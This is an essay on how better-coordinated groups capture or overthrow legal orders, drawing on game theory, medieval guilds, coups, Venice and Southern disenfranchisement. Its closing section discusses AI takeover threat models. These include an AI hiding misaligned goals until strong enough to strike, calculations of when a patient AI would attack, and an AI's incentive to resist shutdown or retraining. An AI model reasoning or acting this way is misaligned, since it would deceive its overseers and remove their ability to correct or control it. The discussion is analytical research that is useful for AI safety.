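Suppose there were 100 meetings between a strong group and a weak one. In 50 the two lived in peace, in 20 they fought and both survived, and in 30 the strong destroyed the weak. If chroniclers recorded all 20 wars but only 10 of the peaceful cases and 10 of the destructions, a historian would find peace in a quarter of the recorded cases, though the true figure is half. If they recorded all 20 wars, 40 of the peaceful cases and none of the destructions, the historian would find peace in two thirds of the recorded cases.

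Both errors are possible in North America. Twentieth-century estimates of the population north of urban Mexico when Europeans arrived range from 1.2 million to 18 million, so nobody knows even roughly how many people's descendants are missing. The United States census did not count any Native Americans until 1860, or those on reservations until 1900. A study of treaties also leaves out groups that the government never thought strong enough to require a treaty.

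Lists of states have a similar gap. A standard list in research on war counts a state before 1920 only if Britain and France had sent diplomats there. It therefore omits many African kingdoms that Europeans conquered, which makes the losses of weak societies look smaller than they were. In studies of riots, a town that drove out its entire minority may look peaceful afterwards because no members of the minority remain there to be attacked.

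The best remedy is to list the cases before looking at how they ended. Jha did something close to this by following medieval ports into the twentieth century, including those that had long since lost their trade, but nobody can do the same for peoples whose names did not survive.

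## What a better-coordinated group can do to a legal order

Barnett's points about the losses and risks of fighting are a much stronger argument against overthrowing a legal order than against capturing it, in which a group keeps the courts running but changes what they enforce.

Suppose some landowners hold land that yields 40 of a country's 100 sacks of grain. A coup would give them a 60 per cent chance of taking all 100 sacks, but they would lose everything if it failed. It would also use up 20 sacks either way. They can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 sacks, which is what they already have. Suppose they can instead spend 2 sacks persuading the assembly to let only landowners sit on juries, and friendly verdicts then bring them another 15. They end up with 53 sacks, and the same judges keep hearing cases.

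A better-coordinated group still needs other people to tolerate what it does. Whether each person does so depends largely on what they expect the others to do.

### A ruler who robs one group at a time

A law restrains a ruler only if somebody will act against him when he breaks it. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects others to choose. In his game, a ruler faces two groups, A and B, and loses power only if both resist. Each group can submit or, at some loss to itself, resist.

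Here is a version with illustrative figures. If the ruler leaves everyone alone, he gets 2 from his office and each group has 8. Robbing a group takes 6 from it, but half of that goes to waste and the ruler gets only 3. He can also rob A alone and give B a bribe of 1. Resistance costs a group 1. If both groups resist, they recover what he took and he is left with nothing. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ruler, A and B, in that order:

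| | Both submit | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He robs both** | 8, 2, 2 | 8, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **He robs A and bribes B** | 4, 2, 9 | 4, 1, 9 | 4, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs both groups, there are two equilibria, because each group does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Either both resist and end up with 7 each, or both submit and end up with 2 each, because a group that resists alone ends up with 1. If he robs only A, B does better to submit whatever A does, and A has no reason to resist alone. The ruler therefore always robs somebody in a single round.

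If the game repeats every year, B may defend A for selfish reasons. Suppose both groups expect that if either fails to help the other, they will never act together again and the ruler will rob them both every year. By taking the bribe, B gets 9 this year and 2 in each later year. By resisting, it gets 7 this year and 8 in each later year. It resists if

7 + 8δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ is at least one quarter. Even rather impatient groups can therefore hold the ruler to the law, and a ruler who expects them to resist will rob nobody.

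In another equilibrium, which is just as durable, the ruler robs A and pays B every year, and B backs him. He doesn't rob B because both groups would then resist. B gets 9 a year instead of the 8 it would have under equal rights, so it has no reason to change sides, however patient it is. This is the simplest form of capture. The government stays in power and B's rights are secure, but A has lost three quarters of what it had.

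The arrangement wastes 3 a year, so by Barnett's reasoning there should be a better bargain, and there is. The ruler gets only 3 from robbing A, so it cannot pay B more than 3. A loses 6, so it could pay B 4 a year to change sides, which would leave B with 12 and A with 4 instead of 2. But B has to believe that A will keep paying once the ruler has backed down. Even then, A would be buying protection rather than living under a law that protects both groups equally.

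Weingast applies the game to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had attacked the political rights of one faction, the Whigs, while the rival Tories went along. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two factions joined against him and he lost his throne. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed things a king must not do, so each faction knew what the other would resist. The settlement did nothing for Catholics, whom neither faction wanted to defend, and Parliament soon passed new laws against them.

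In the laboratory, leaders usually exploit the division between the groups. When the economists Cason and Mui had people play a game of this kind once, leaders left both potential victims alone only 7 per cent of the time. This rose to between 25 and 37 per cent when the potential victims could tell each other whether they meant to resist, even though they were free to do otherwise. Talking helped more than it would have among purely selfish players, but most leaders still robbed at least one victim. In a repeated version, Cason and Mui replaced each individual with a small group that decided together. This did not change how often leaders tried to divide their subordinates or how often the subordinates resisted.

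### Rules that many people can enforce

People who want to act together against a wrongdoer first need to agree on what counts as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, use this to explain why legal rules tend to be general and public, and why courts give their reasons openly. Their model has no central enforcement, so rules hold only if ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to deal with them. If two people rely on their own judgement, they may object to different acts, and neither can count on the other's help. With a public rule, each knows which acts the other will treat as wrong.

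The rule must also give both A and B a reason to take part. Suppose that B loses 1 by helping to punish someone who has wronged A, and gains 6 from A's help when B is the victim. B then benefits overall if it is the victim in more than one case out of seven. A rule that protected only A would give B no reason to help, so a rule that depends on many enforcers has to be fairly general. Likewise, an agent so strong that hardly anyone dares to wrong it has little reason to join in, even though the others need its help most.

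Hadfield and Weingast include medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the medieval law merchant among their cases of law without central force. The law merchant is a doubtful example, given what Kadens found.

Coordination matters inside the government too, because a ruler needs officials to carry out his orders. If he can punish only ten of his hundred officials, one who refuses alone will certainly be punished, but the risk falls to one in ten if they all refuse. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that well-known human rights laws can help officials coordinate, because each then has some idea which orders his colleagues will think illegitimate. Publicising such laws could therefore restrain a government even where no court would dare to rule against it.

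Rulers have a corresponding reason to keep people from learning what others think. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists limits on the press among the common practices of dictators, who accept a less efficient bureaucracy to stay in power.

Publicity also helps enforce unjust laws. If a statute bars members of A from owning land, every clerk and neighbour knows what the others will do when someone from A tries to register a farm. A clerk who privately thinks the statute is wrong will expect to be alone in disobeying it. People may also keep enforcing a law they dislike because they need the rest of the legal system and do not want to weaken it. A group that writes the rules can therefore get many people outside it to enforce them.

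### Why small groups organise first

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are often better at getting rules written in their favour. Suppose ten millers want a statute closing every other mill. It would bring each of them 1,000 marks a year and cost each of 10,000 villagers 2 marks, so the villagers would lose twice as much as the millers gained.

Getting the statute passed costs 500 marks, and any one of the millers would gain by paying the whole sum himself. Defeating it would also cost 500 marks and would save the villagers 20,000, but no villager will spend 500 marks to save 2, and each would rather leave the expense to the others. In general, if a benefit is worth V to a group and costs C to obtain, a member who receives a fraction s of it will pay for it alone when sV is greater than C. If the shares are equal, this happens when the group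 has fewer than V/C members. The ten millers meet this condition, since their V/C is 20, but the 10,000 villagers do not, since theirs is 40.

A small group can also see who is shirking. A large one usually needs compulsion or what Olson called a selective incentive, something that only contributors receive. The settlers who sent for an army at the taxpayers' expense had the same advantage as the millers. But numbers do matter when acting together is easy, as when newcomers to the Californian river bar outnumbered the first miners.

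The millers also need a government strong enough to close the other mills, and such a government could rob the millers. The economist Erturk explains how an elite can both use a state and restrain it. A state's threats are believable only if carrying them out would not take too many resources. When the elite approves of a threat, nearly all its members comply, and the state can easily punish the few who don't. When it disapproves, all of them refuse together, and punishing everyone would take too many resources. The millers could therefore have the state fine any miller who undercuts the others, and still prevent it from raising their taxes. The villagers would have no such protection unless they could also refuse together.

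### Fear of being next

Agents in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle could not form alliances. If agents can form alliances, each must consider what his allies will do to him after they win. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies this problem under deliberately harsh assumptions. Any set of agents with more than half the total power can permanently expel the rest. Those who remain divide the benefits in proportion to their power, and no promise is binding.

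Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them can expel the third, but no agent can expel another alone.

| Who joins forces | Their combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 expels 4 |

In each pair, the stronger member has more than half of the pair's power and would expel the weaker one. The weaker member foresees this and refuses to join. All three therefore stay, although none cares what happens to the others.

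Now add a fourth agent with a power of 6. The total is 18, and the original three have 12 of it, enough to expel the newcomer. They have no reason to fear what comes afterwards, because no pair among them can safely turn on the third. Expelling the newcomer raises each one's share by half, and the weakest goes from a sixth of the benefits to a quarter. So they expel the strongest agent of all. (The newcomer could form a stable trio with any two of the others, but all three prefer the trio without him because it has the least total power to share with.)

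The weakest of the original three agents, with power 3, is safe because the agent with power 4 is afraid of the agent with power 5. If the strongest agent's power falls from 5 to 4, the weakest loses this protection. The two strongest are then equal and neither can expel the other, so together they can safely expel the weakest.

A rule meant to protect minorities can have the same effect. Suppose that an expulsion requires more than two thirds of the power instead of more than half. With the original powers, 4 and 5 together have 9 of the 12, which is enough to expel 3. Afterwards 5 would need more than 6 of the remaining 9 to expel 4, so the stricter rule makes it safe for 4 to join 5 in expelling 3.

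This gives Barnett a reason to expect powerful agents to defend weak ones even without goodwill, since each may worry about being next. But the protection lasts only while the powerful cannot trust each other. If 4 and 5 could make a binding contract with each other, they would expel 3 and each would end up with a third more. A group whose members can make binding agreements with each other but not with outsiders is therefore more dangerous to outsiders than an equally strong group whose members distrust one another.

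In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, each agent's power stays the same after an expulsion. The economist James Jordan lets robbery itself change the balance in *Pillage and property* (2006). Any coalition can rob a weaker one for certain and at no cost. In one version a coalition's power is simply its total wealth, so a successful robber grows stronger. Anyone whom the robbery leaves no worse off stays out of it. With 100 sacks among three people, this gives:

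| Sacks held by A, B and C | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25 | Nobody robs anyone |
| 50, 30, 20 | B robs C, leaving 50, 50, 0 |
| A third each | Two of them rob the other and split everything evenly |
| 60, 20, 20 | A robs both and has 100 |

In the first row, A is strong enough to rob B. But A would then have 75 sacks and could rob C, so C sides with B, and their combined 50 sacks match A's. In the second row, B can rob C without alarming A, because A and B would be equally strong afterwards. In the third row, any two of the three equals can gang up on the other, so equality doesn't keep anyone safe, although Hobbes thought it gave everyone a reason to accept law.

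A balance of power also protects very few divisions of property. *Pillage and property* proves that the number of stable divisions is always finite, so one extra sack for C in the first row would end the balance. But property law has to protect people whose holdings change with every harvest. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) finds that the balance is typically too delicate to support every efficient outcome. A broader definition of stability, the legitimate set, can support them all for many ways of measuring power.

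Both models ignore what robbers might lose in a robbery and the chance that it will fail. Robbery is less tempting when the robbers expect losses, so some divisions that the table rules out would survive. But adding such losses to the models would not restore the weakest agent's protection if the others could rob him while losing little.

### Merchants who could close a port

People who coordinate well can also use their advantage to hold a stronger party to the law. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds did this for foreign traders in medieval Europe. A ruler who wanted trade could promise to protect visiting merchants, but he could still rob them or let his subjects do it. Rulers knew that this risk kept merchants away. In 1283 Edward I of England complained that the lack of security was putting them off, "to the detriment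 of merchants and of the whole kingdom".

It might seem that a merchant could protect himself by refusing to come back. But this stops working when trade is large. Suppose that x merchants visiting a city do 200x − x² marks of business a year. Business is greatest with 100 merchants, who do 10,000 marks' worth. After paying for guards and courts, the city keeps 5 per cent of this in tolls. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves it 5 marks this year. Its later losses, at a discount factor of 0.9, depend on how many merchants then stay away:

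| Who stays away | Cost to the city today, in marks |
|---|---|
| The victim | 0.45 |
| The victim and two friends | 4.05 |
| All 100 merchants | 4,500 |

One merchant's absence hardly affects the city, because the other merchants make nearly all the sales he would have made. Even if two friends would stay away with him, the city still does better by cheating him. A boycott by all 100 merchants would easily deter the city from cheating.

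Such a boycott is hard to keep going. While most merchants stay away, each one who returns is valuable to the city, and he can believe its promise to treat him well because it would not want to lose his trade again. With these figures, the city could lure back 94 of the 100 merchants in this way, and the boycott would then cost it less than 2 marks a year. To maintain a boycott, the guild therefore has to be able to punish members who break it. Greif's *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* describes how some guilds did this. A guild often had exclusive trading rights in its home town, and a member who broke a boycott could lose them. This was a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Under Flemish rules of 1240, such a member could no longer sell, lodge or eat with the others, and anyone who ignored his exclusion paid a fine of 5 shillings.

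The German merchants in Bruges learned the importance of discipline over several decades. In 1280 they and most of the other foreign merchants moved their trade to the nearby town of Aardenburg because Bruges kept violating their privileges. Two years later the city signed a new agreement and the merchants came back. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, whose association in Bruges had no power over merchants back home.

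In 1284, after Norwegians had plundered a German ship, a group of German towns cut off Norway's supplies of grain and beer and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading stations abroad. Norway suffered a famine and gave in. In 1307 the Germans boycotted Bruges again, this time alone. Within two years the city agreed to terms, which it kept for decades. In 1358 Bruges tried to break a third boycott by offering Cologne special privileges. Cologne refused, since any town that defied the boycott would have been permanently excluded from the league, and Bruges gave in in 1360.

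The comparison between 1280 and 1307 is good evidence because the same city treated organised and disorganised merchants differently, though much else may have changed in those 27 years. The argument about internal punishment is also open to dispute. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) rework the model in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* and conclude that guilds had to be able to limit their membership but did not need to punish members who broke a boycott.

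Genoa had less success with Tabriz, in Persia. In 1340 the city's ruler seized the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa banned trade there. Four years later he promised compensation and good treatment, and the merchants hurried back. They were robbed, and many were killed. Persia was breaking up at the time, so the ruler may not have expected to hold Tabriz long enough for the loss of their trade to hurt him.

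Economic historians have more often seen guilds as cartels that won privileges for their members and kept other merchants out. Greif thinks that the two views are compatible, but that the cartel theory alone does not explain why powerful rulers helped foreigners to organise. The Germans seem to have used their organisation for both protection and privileges. After 1360 their safety in Bruges was no longer in question, and disputes were mostly over trading privileges.

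## Coups and legal exclusion in practice

Nearly every state maintains an army that could overthrow it. The army has most of the country's heavy weapons and trains its members to act together on command, so it is stronger and better coordinated than the civilians it is supposed to protect. Kohn (1997), in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, counts keeping soldiers under political authority among the oldest problems of government. Armies are therefore a good test of Barnett's view that a better-coordinated group does not necessarily bring down the legal order.

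### How often soldiers seize power

The most widely used list of coups comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). (Jonathan Powell is not the Powell who wrote about war and commitment.) They define a coup as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the head of government. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne still update the list, most recently for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. VOA's *By The Numbers* counted 492 attempts in the list up to October 2023. Singh's *Seizing Power* has a separate count, and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a larger one that covers more kinds of events.

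| Count | Period | Attempts, including successes | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | about half |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–October 2023 | 492 | about half |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880, plus 281 conspiracies | 54% |

The years that each of the world's states has existed since 1950 add up to more than 12,000. On Powell and Thyne's count, the average country therefore faced a coup attempt about once every 25 years and lost its government to one about once every 50 years.

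Few countries are close to this average. According to Lawfare, Singh found that 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with 67 per cent in Latin America and 50 per cent in Asia. John Londregan and Keith Poole estimated in 1990 that a coup was 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes, in summarising Singh, that earlier coups also raise the risk of another.

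Dictatorships are more at risk of coups than democracies. FREE Policy Briefs counts 232 successful coups in 94 states, about a quarter of which overthrew elected governments. Democracies made up roughly two fifths of all governments over the period, so a dictatorship was about twice as likely to fall to a coup. Income may explain part of this difference, since democracies tend to be richer.

Coups became rarer after 2000 but have since become more common again, mainly in Africa. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* gives an average of about four a year in Africa from 1960 to 2000 and two a year from 2000 to 2019. Those figures appear to include failed attempts, so perhaps two a year succeeded in the first period and one a year in the second. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups between August 2020 and November 2025, which is again almost two a year. An attempt in Niger failed, as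 did one in Benin soon after November 2025. Outside Africa, Myanmar's army took power in February 2021.

About half of coup attempts succeed, but officers mostly try when they expect to win, so armies that have not tried would probably do worse. Still, hundreds of groups of plotters have gone ahead despite the risk of losing, which is one of Barnett's reasons for expecting restraint.

A coup can also remove a ruler without destroying the legal order. Soldiers often suspend the constitution while the courts keep deciding ordinary cases about debts and land. On the other hand, the lists of coups leave out armies that get what they want by threatening one.

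### Guessing which side will win

An army is a coordinated group only if its officers act together, and in a coup they have to decide quickly whether to do so. Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. He rejects the two usual comparisons, with a battle that the stronger side wins and with an election that the more popular side wins.

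Suppose an officer prefers the present government. Backing it is worth 12 to him if it survives, and joining the coup is worth 8 if the coup succeeds. Being on the losing side means prison or death, which he counts as −40. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, joining is worth 8q − 40(1 − q), and staying loyal is worth 12(1 − q) − 40q. He joins once q is above 0.52. A colleague with the opposite preference joins once q is above 0.48, so the two will nearly always make the same choice even though they want different governments.

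Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. A broadcasting station can be more useful for this than an arsenal. High rank also helps, and Singh found that senior plotters succeed more often.

The government can use the same method. In Spain in 1981, rebels held the parliament at gunpoint and sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos called the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day. In Benin, soldiers announced that they had ousted the president, but his staff replied that he was safe and that the army was regaining control.

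Singh's theory draws on 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. Participants should know what they were thinking, but an officer who joined the winners has a reason to say later that the outcome was never in doubt. If the theory is right, a constitution can protect a government even from soldiers who do not respect the constitution, as long as each expects the others to obey it.

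### What a loyal army costs

A ruler can also pay his soldiers enough to keep them loyal. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) study a government that needs an effective army but knows that such an army could remove it. According to the summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014), they find that a ruler offers enough future pay to prevent a coup if he can commit to it, and otherwise keeps the army small.

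Suppose the state has an income of 100 this year and 100 next year, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that the two years are worth 190 today. A strong army that attempts a coup has a 0.6 probability of seizing all of it and gets nothing if it fails. A coup is therefore worth 114 to the army. Pay of 60 in each year is worth the same, so paying slightly more than that keeps the army loyal.

Suppose the soldiers expect the ruler to disband them next year, when an outside danger will have passed. They would need to be paid the whole 114 this year, but the state has only 100. This is the same commitment problem that led a declining power to attack a rising one. A weak army with a one-in-ten chance of a successful coup would cost only 19, but would be little use against an invader.

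A known outside threat may make it easier for a ruler to keep the army loyal. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) shows that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always do so with some combination of benefits and restrictions.

Leon (2014), in *Loyalty for sale*, found that coups are more likely where military spending is a small share of the economy. Econlib (2016) reports that raising spending by one standard deviation lowered the probability of a coup from 18 to 8 per cent for the average country and period. Leon also found that spending rises more after a successful coup than after a failed one, which suggests that soldiers who take power use it to pay themselves more. However, his measure does not distinguish a small army from a badly paid one, and in Besley and Robinson's model a government can guard against coups by keeping its army small.

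Their model also has no citizens who can rebel. Amegashie adds them and finds that a weaker army can sometimes demand more, because the ruler must make it worthwhile for soldiers to fight a crowd. A ruler can prevent a coup and still be unable to get soldiers to shoot. Egypt's army, he argues, was unlikely to remove President Mubarak on its own, but it would not use force to save him in 2011.

Pay alone cannot explain why armies in rich democracies refrain from coups. Most of these countries spend a few per cent of national income on their armed forces, far less than a junta could take.

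### Soldiers' ties to civilians

Another possible explanation is affection. Soldiers grow up among civilians, marry them and usually go back to living as civilians, so they may not want to rule them by force.

The Mamluks were an extreme case of an army without such ties. They were enslaved soldiers whom the rulers of Egypt bought abroad as boys, partly because they had no local families or factions to serve. They seized the state in 1250 and ruled it until 1517. This fits the idea that ties restrain soldiers, but it is only one case, and armies with local ties have seized power too. Soldiers in Mali have civilian relatives, as soldiers in Denmark do, yet Mali had coups in August 2020 and May 2021. Since almost all armies have these ties, they cannot explain why some armies stage coups and others do not.

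They may do more to explain why soldiers refuse to fire on crowds. During Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, senior intelligence officials warned that the army and security services would defend civilians if interior ministry troops entered Kyiv. But they also warned that using force against peaceful rallies could lead to prosecution, so even here both sympathy and self-interest were reasons for restraint.

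According to *Self-reinforcing civilian control*, officers come over time to share a norm that civilians should govern, and they learn that civilian rule can withstand a challenge. That lesson is an incentive in Singh's sense, because an officer who expects no one to follow him will not start a coup. The norm supports the incentive, since an officer who knows that his colleagues disapprove of coups has good reason to expect them to refuse. This makes it hard to measure how much each contributes. Attachment to civilians probably plays some part in both, but a long record without coups can keep even indifferent officers loyal.

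Such a record is hard to rebuild once a country has lost it. Niger's General Tiani took power in 2023 after his troops overthrew the elected president. Three years later other soldiers nearly took it from him, and according to the Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup*, he relied on Russian forces to suppress them.

### Venice closes its council

Coups are easy to recognise, but in Venice a group took control of the legal order by passing laws, and most of the city's institutions kept working.

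Puga and Trefler (2014), in *International trade and institutional change*, trace how trade first opened Venetian politics and then helped close it. Until about 1300, long-distance trade enriched a wide group of merchants. They used their new power to end the doge's de facto hereditary rule over the city in 1032 and to establish a parliament, the Great Council, in 1172. They also developed the colleganza, a contract in which one merchant put up the money and another sailed with the goods. In a common version, the traveller supplied no capital and kept a quarter of the profit, so a poor man could work his way up.

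Successful newcomers then competed with the families that were already rich. In 1297 the Great Council made re-election easy for its current and recent members and entry harder for everyone else. Over the next three decades membership became hereditary. Nobles also gained control of the most profitable voyages, which used state-owned galleys. The city auctioned the right to operate the galleys, but only nobles could bid.

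To see who gained, Puga and Trefler collected the names of 8,178 council members and compared their families' use of the colleganza before and after 1297. They then followed the families through 6,959 marriages between 1400 and 1599. Families that were powerful before the closure did best and used marriage to keep the galley trade among themselves.

The historian Frederic Lane viewed the reform of 1297 more favorably. The council more than doubled in size in the following years, and he thought the reform was meant to calm quarrels between factions by settling who belonged. Both accounts can be true, since a ruling group may admit many people before closing its membership, and a larger group leaves fewer strong enemies outside.

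A group of Venetian nobles attempted a coup in 1310, and a doge attempted another in 1355. Both failed, and the republic lasted until Napoleon ended it in 1797. Venice was therefore one of Europe's best examples of a stable legal order for five centuries, and for nearly all of that time its laws kept most Venetians out of government.

### Louisiana's voting rolls

Venice wrote its exclusion openly into law, but the American South had to hide its own, because since 1870 the US Constitution had forbidden states to deny anyone the vote on account of race. Mississippi got around this in 1890 with a poll tax and a test of whether a voter could read or explain a passage of the state constitution. The other southern states followed with their own versions.

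Louisiana's constitution of 1898 required voters to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300. It exempted men who could vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Almost no Black men in Louisiana could vote then. The president of the convention asked the delegates, rhetorically, whether the rule stopped Black men from voting and whether that was what they had come to do.

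| Year | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |
| 1904 | 1,342 | no comparable figure |

In three years the number of Black voters fell by 96 per cent. White registration fell by almost a quarter because the exemption was open only to men who registered by September 1898. The exemption served as a bribe to poor white men, like the one in Weingast's game, but it was a small one, and many of them still lost their votes.

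In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), Jackson Giles sued on behalf of more than 5,000 Black citizens of Montgomery, Alabama, whom officials had refused to register to vote. The Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Holmes wrote that relief from a great political wrong had to come from the people of the state or from the political branches of government, even though Giles's complaint was that he had no say in choosing the state's government or its members of Congress.

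The economist Suresh Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, estimated that laws taking away people's vote also reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, with no clear effect on white schools.

Black citizens made up almost half of Louisiana's population, but numbers alone did not protect them. They had depended partly on the federal government, a stronger outsider. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but it died in the Senate, and southern lawmakers could be fairly confident that no one would stop them.

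### Wilmington, November 1898

A group in Wilmington, North Carolina, used both methods. In 1898 Wilmington was the state's largest city, and most of its people were Black. A coalition of Black and white politicians governed it. On 8 November, white Democrats won the state elections with the help of fraud and armed intimidation, but the city's officials were not up for election.

Two days later, an armed white crowd burned the office of the city's Black newspaper and began shooting people in the streets. At least 14 Black residents died, and some estimates are above 60. The leaders then marched to city hall and forced the mayor and aldermen to resign. They kept up legal appearances by having the aldermen resign one at a time and having the board elect the leaders' chosen replacement each time. Alfred Waddell, who had led the crowd, was mayor by evening. President McKinley did not intervene.

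The coup's leaders had taken the city by force, but they could still have lost it in another election. In 1899 the new legislature drafted a literacy test and a poll tax with an exemption like Louisiana's, and voters approved them in 1900. By the usual figures, the number of Black registered voters in North Carolina fell from 126,000 in 1896 to 6,100 in 1902. The voting laws protected the results of the one-day coup for more than half a century.

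### Which happens more often

Successful coups are common enough to count against a strong version of Barnett's third claim. An average country faces a serious risk, at one successful coup every fifty years, and the risk is much higher in poor countries. The claim holds up very well in rich democracies with a long record of civilian rule.

Nobody keeps a comparable register of capture, and it would be hard to start one because a statute that shuts people out can be legally valid and may take thirty years to have its full effect, whereas a coup breaks the law on a known date. Venice and the South show that exclusion can last, but two known cases can't show how often it happens. Legal exclusion in general was widespread. In 1900 New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. But most of the other countries' legal systems had excluded women from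 the start, so no group had to capture them to bring that about.

The two exclusions also lasted much longer than many juntas do. Burkina Faso's first coup leader of 2022 held power for eight months before other officers removed him. Venice's closed council survived for 500 years, until a foreign army arrived. In the South, excluded citizens organised for decades, but they needed the federal government to enforce their rights. After Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the share of Louisiana's eligible Black citizens who were registered to vote rose from about 32 to 59 per cent in two years.

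## Trade or seizure between humans and more capable AIs

Barnett made his claim about law and trade while arguing that AI systems are unlikely to take over the world by force. The story he was criticising has four steps:

1. Somebody builds an AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, whose values differ sharply from people's.
2. While the AI is weak, it hides this so that nobody shuts it down.
3. Once it is strong enough, it suddenly strikes and takes over.
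4. With nothing left to restrain it, it remakes the world to suit its own goal, which is very bad for people.

Barnett accepted the first two steps and doubted the others. He expected AIs to keep trading and obeying laws, much as people do, because doing so would get them what they want. Those laws would develop from present ones, so people would probably keep substantial rights and perhaps much of the wealth from their investments, even after they became relatively powerless. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within fifty years at about 10 per cent, and thought it might be much higher in the very long run.

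Barnett's first reason was that many AIs of similar strength would compete, so no single one could take over. His second was that even an AI that could take over would also consider whether winning would bring it more than getting rich within the law and buying, say, paperclips. War is wasteful and might fail. He added that human weakness "cuts both ways": a powerful AI could defeat everyone, but it would gain little by doing so, because people would not threaten its power.

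One commenter replied that the waste matters only in relation to the prize. An AI that could eventually surround the sun with solar collectors might not mind spending fifty years repairing the damage from a war on Earth. Patience helped to keep the peace between the farmer and his neighbour, but it makes war more attractive here, because a patient AI loses less from the delay. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a delay of fifty years reduces the value of the prize by more than 99 per cent, while with a factor of 0.9999 it reduces it by half of one per cent.

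The risk of losing can still deter a patient AI. Suppose that under the law people would hold 1 per cent of all resources and the AI would hold the rest. If it attacks, it gets either everything, after a fifty-year delay, or nothing. It should then attack only if it is about 99.5 per cent sure of winning. If people held 10 per cent, it would need to be only about 90 per cent sure. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest in a future he did not hope for, where people own almost nothing.

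A second reply was that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals that people do not want it to have, may not have time to get rich slowly. People may soon learn to build AIs that share their goals, so an AI with a temporary advantage would have to use it before losing it, like any power that expects to decline. A peaceful transfer of power would be hard to arrange in so short a time, and an AI that relies on surprise cannot negotiate first. Property rights might not reassure it. If AIs could own things but had no political say, and acquired more than 95 per cent of all capital within a few years, governments would be tempted to tax or confiscate that capital. Barnett doubted that misaligned AIs would form a single camp, but he agreed that the problem was real and found the argument much more persuasive than others for a sudden takeover.

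Commenters also questioned whether weak people are harmless. As long as people can build new AIs with different goals, they can create a dangerous rival. An AI could deal with this by taking control of chip factories without killing anyone, but people would still lose control of their future. The law that Barnett relied on does not determine who has the weapons, and in the past those who had them often took other people's property.

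### From one fight to many small trades

Salib's proposal to give AIs legal rights is meant to remove some of these reasons to attack. It rests on a game-theory model he developed with the philosopher Simon Goldstein in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The paper starts from present law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If an AI shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals, the owner would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its own goals once the company has shut it down or retrained it, so it has reason to resist. It also has reason to disable people in general, because governments would side with the owner.

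For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order reflects two main assumptions, that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over and that attacking is better than waiting to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

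Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, since it already expects people to destroy it if they can. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose the law lets people who exploit a peaceful AI keep 3,500 but requires them to leave it 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it only 1,000. People do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. Neither side would gain by changing its choice, so there is no war.

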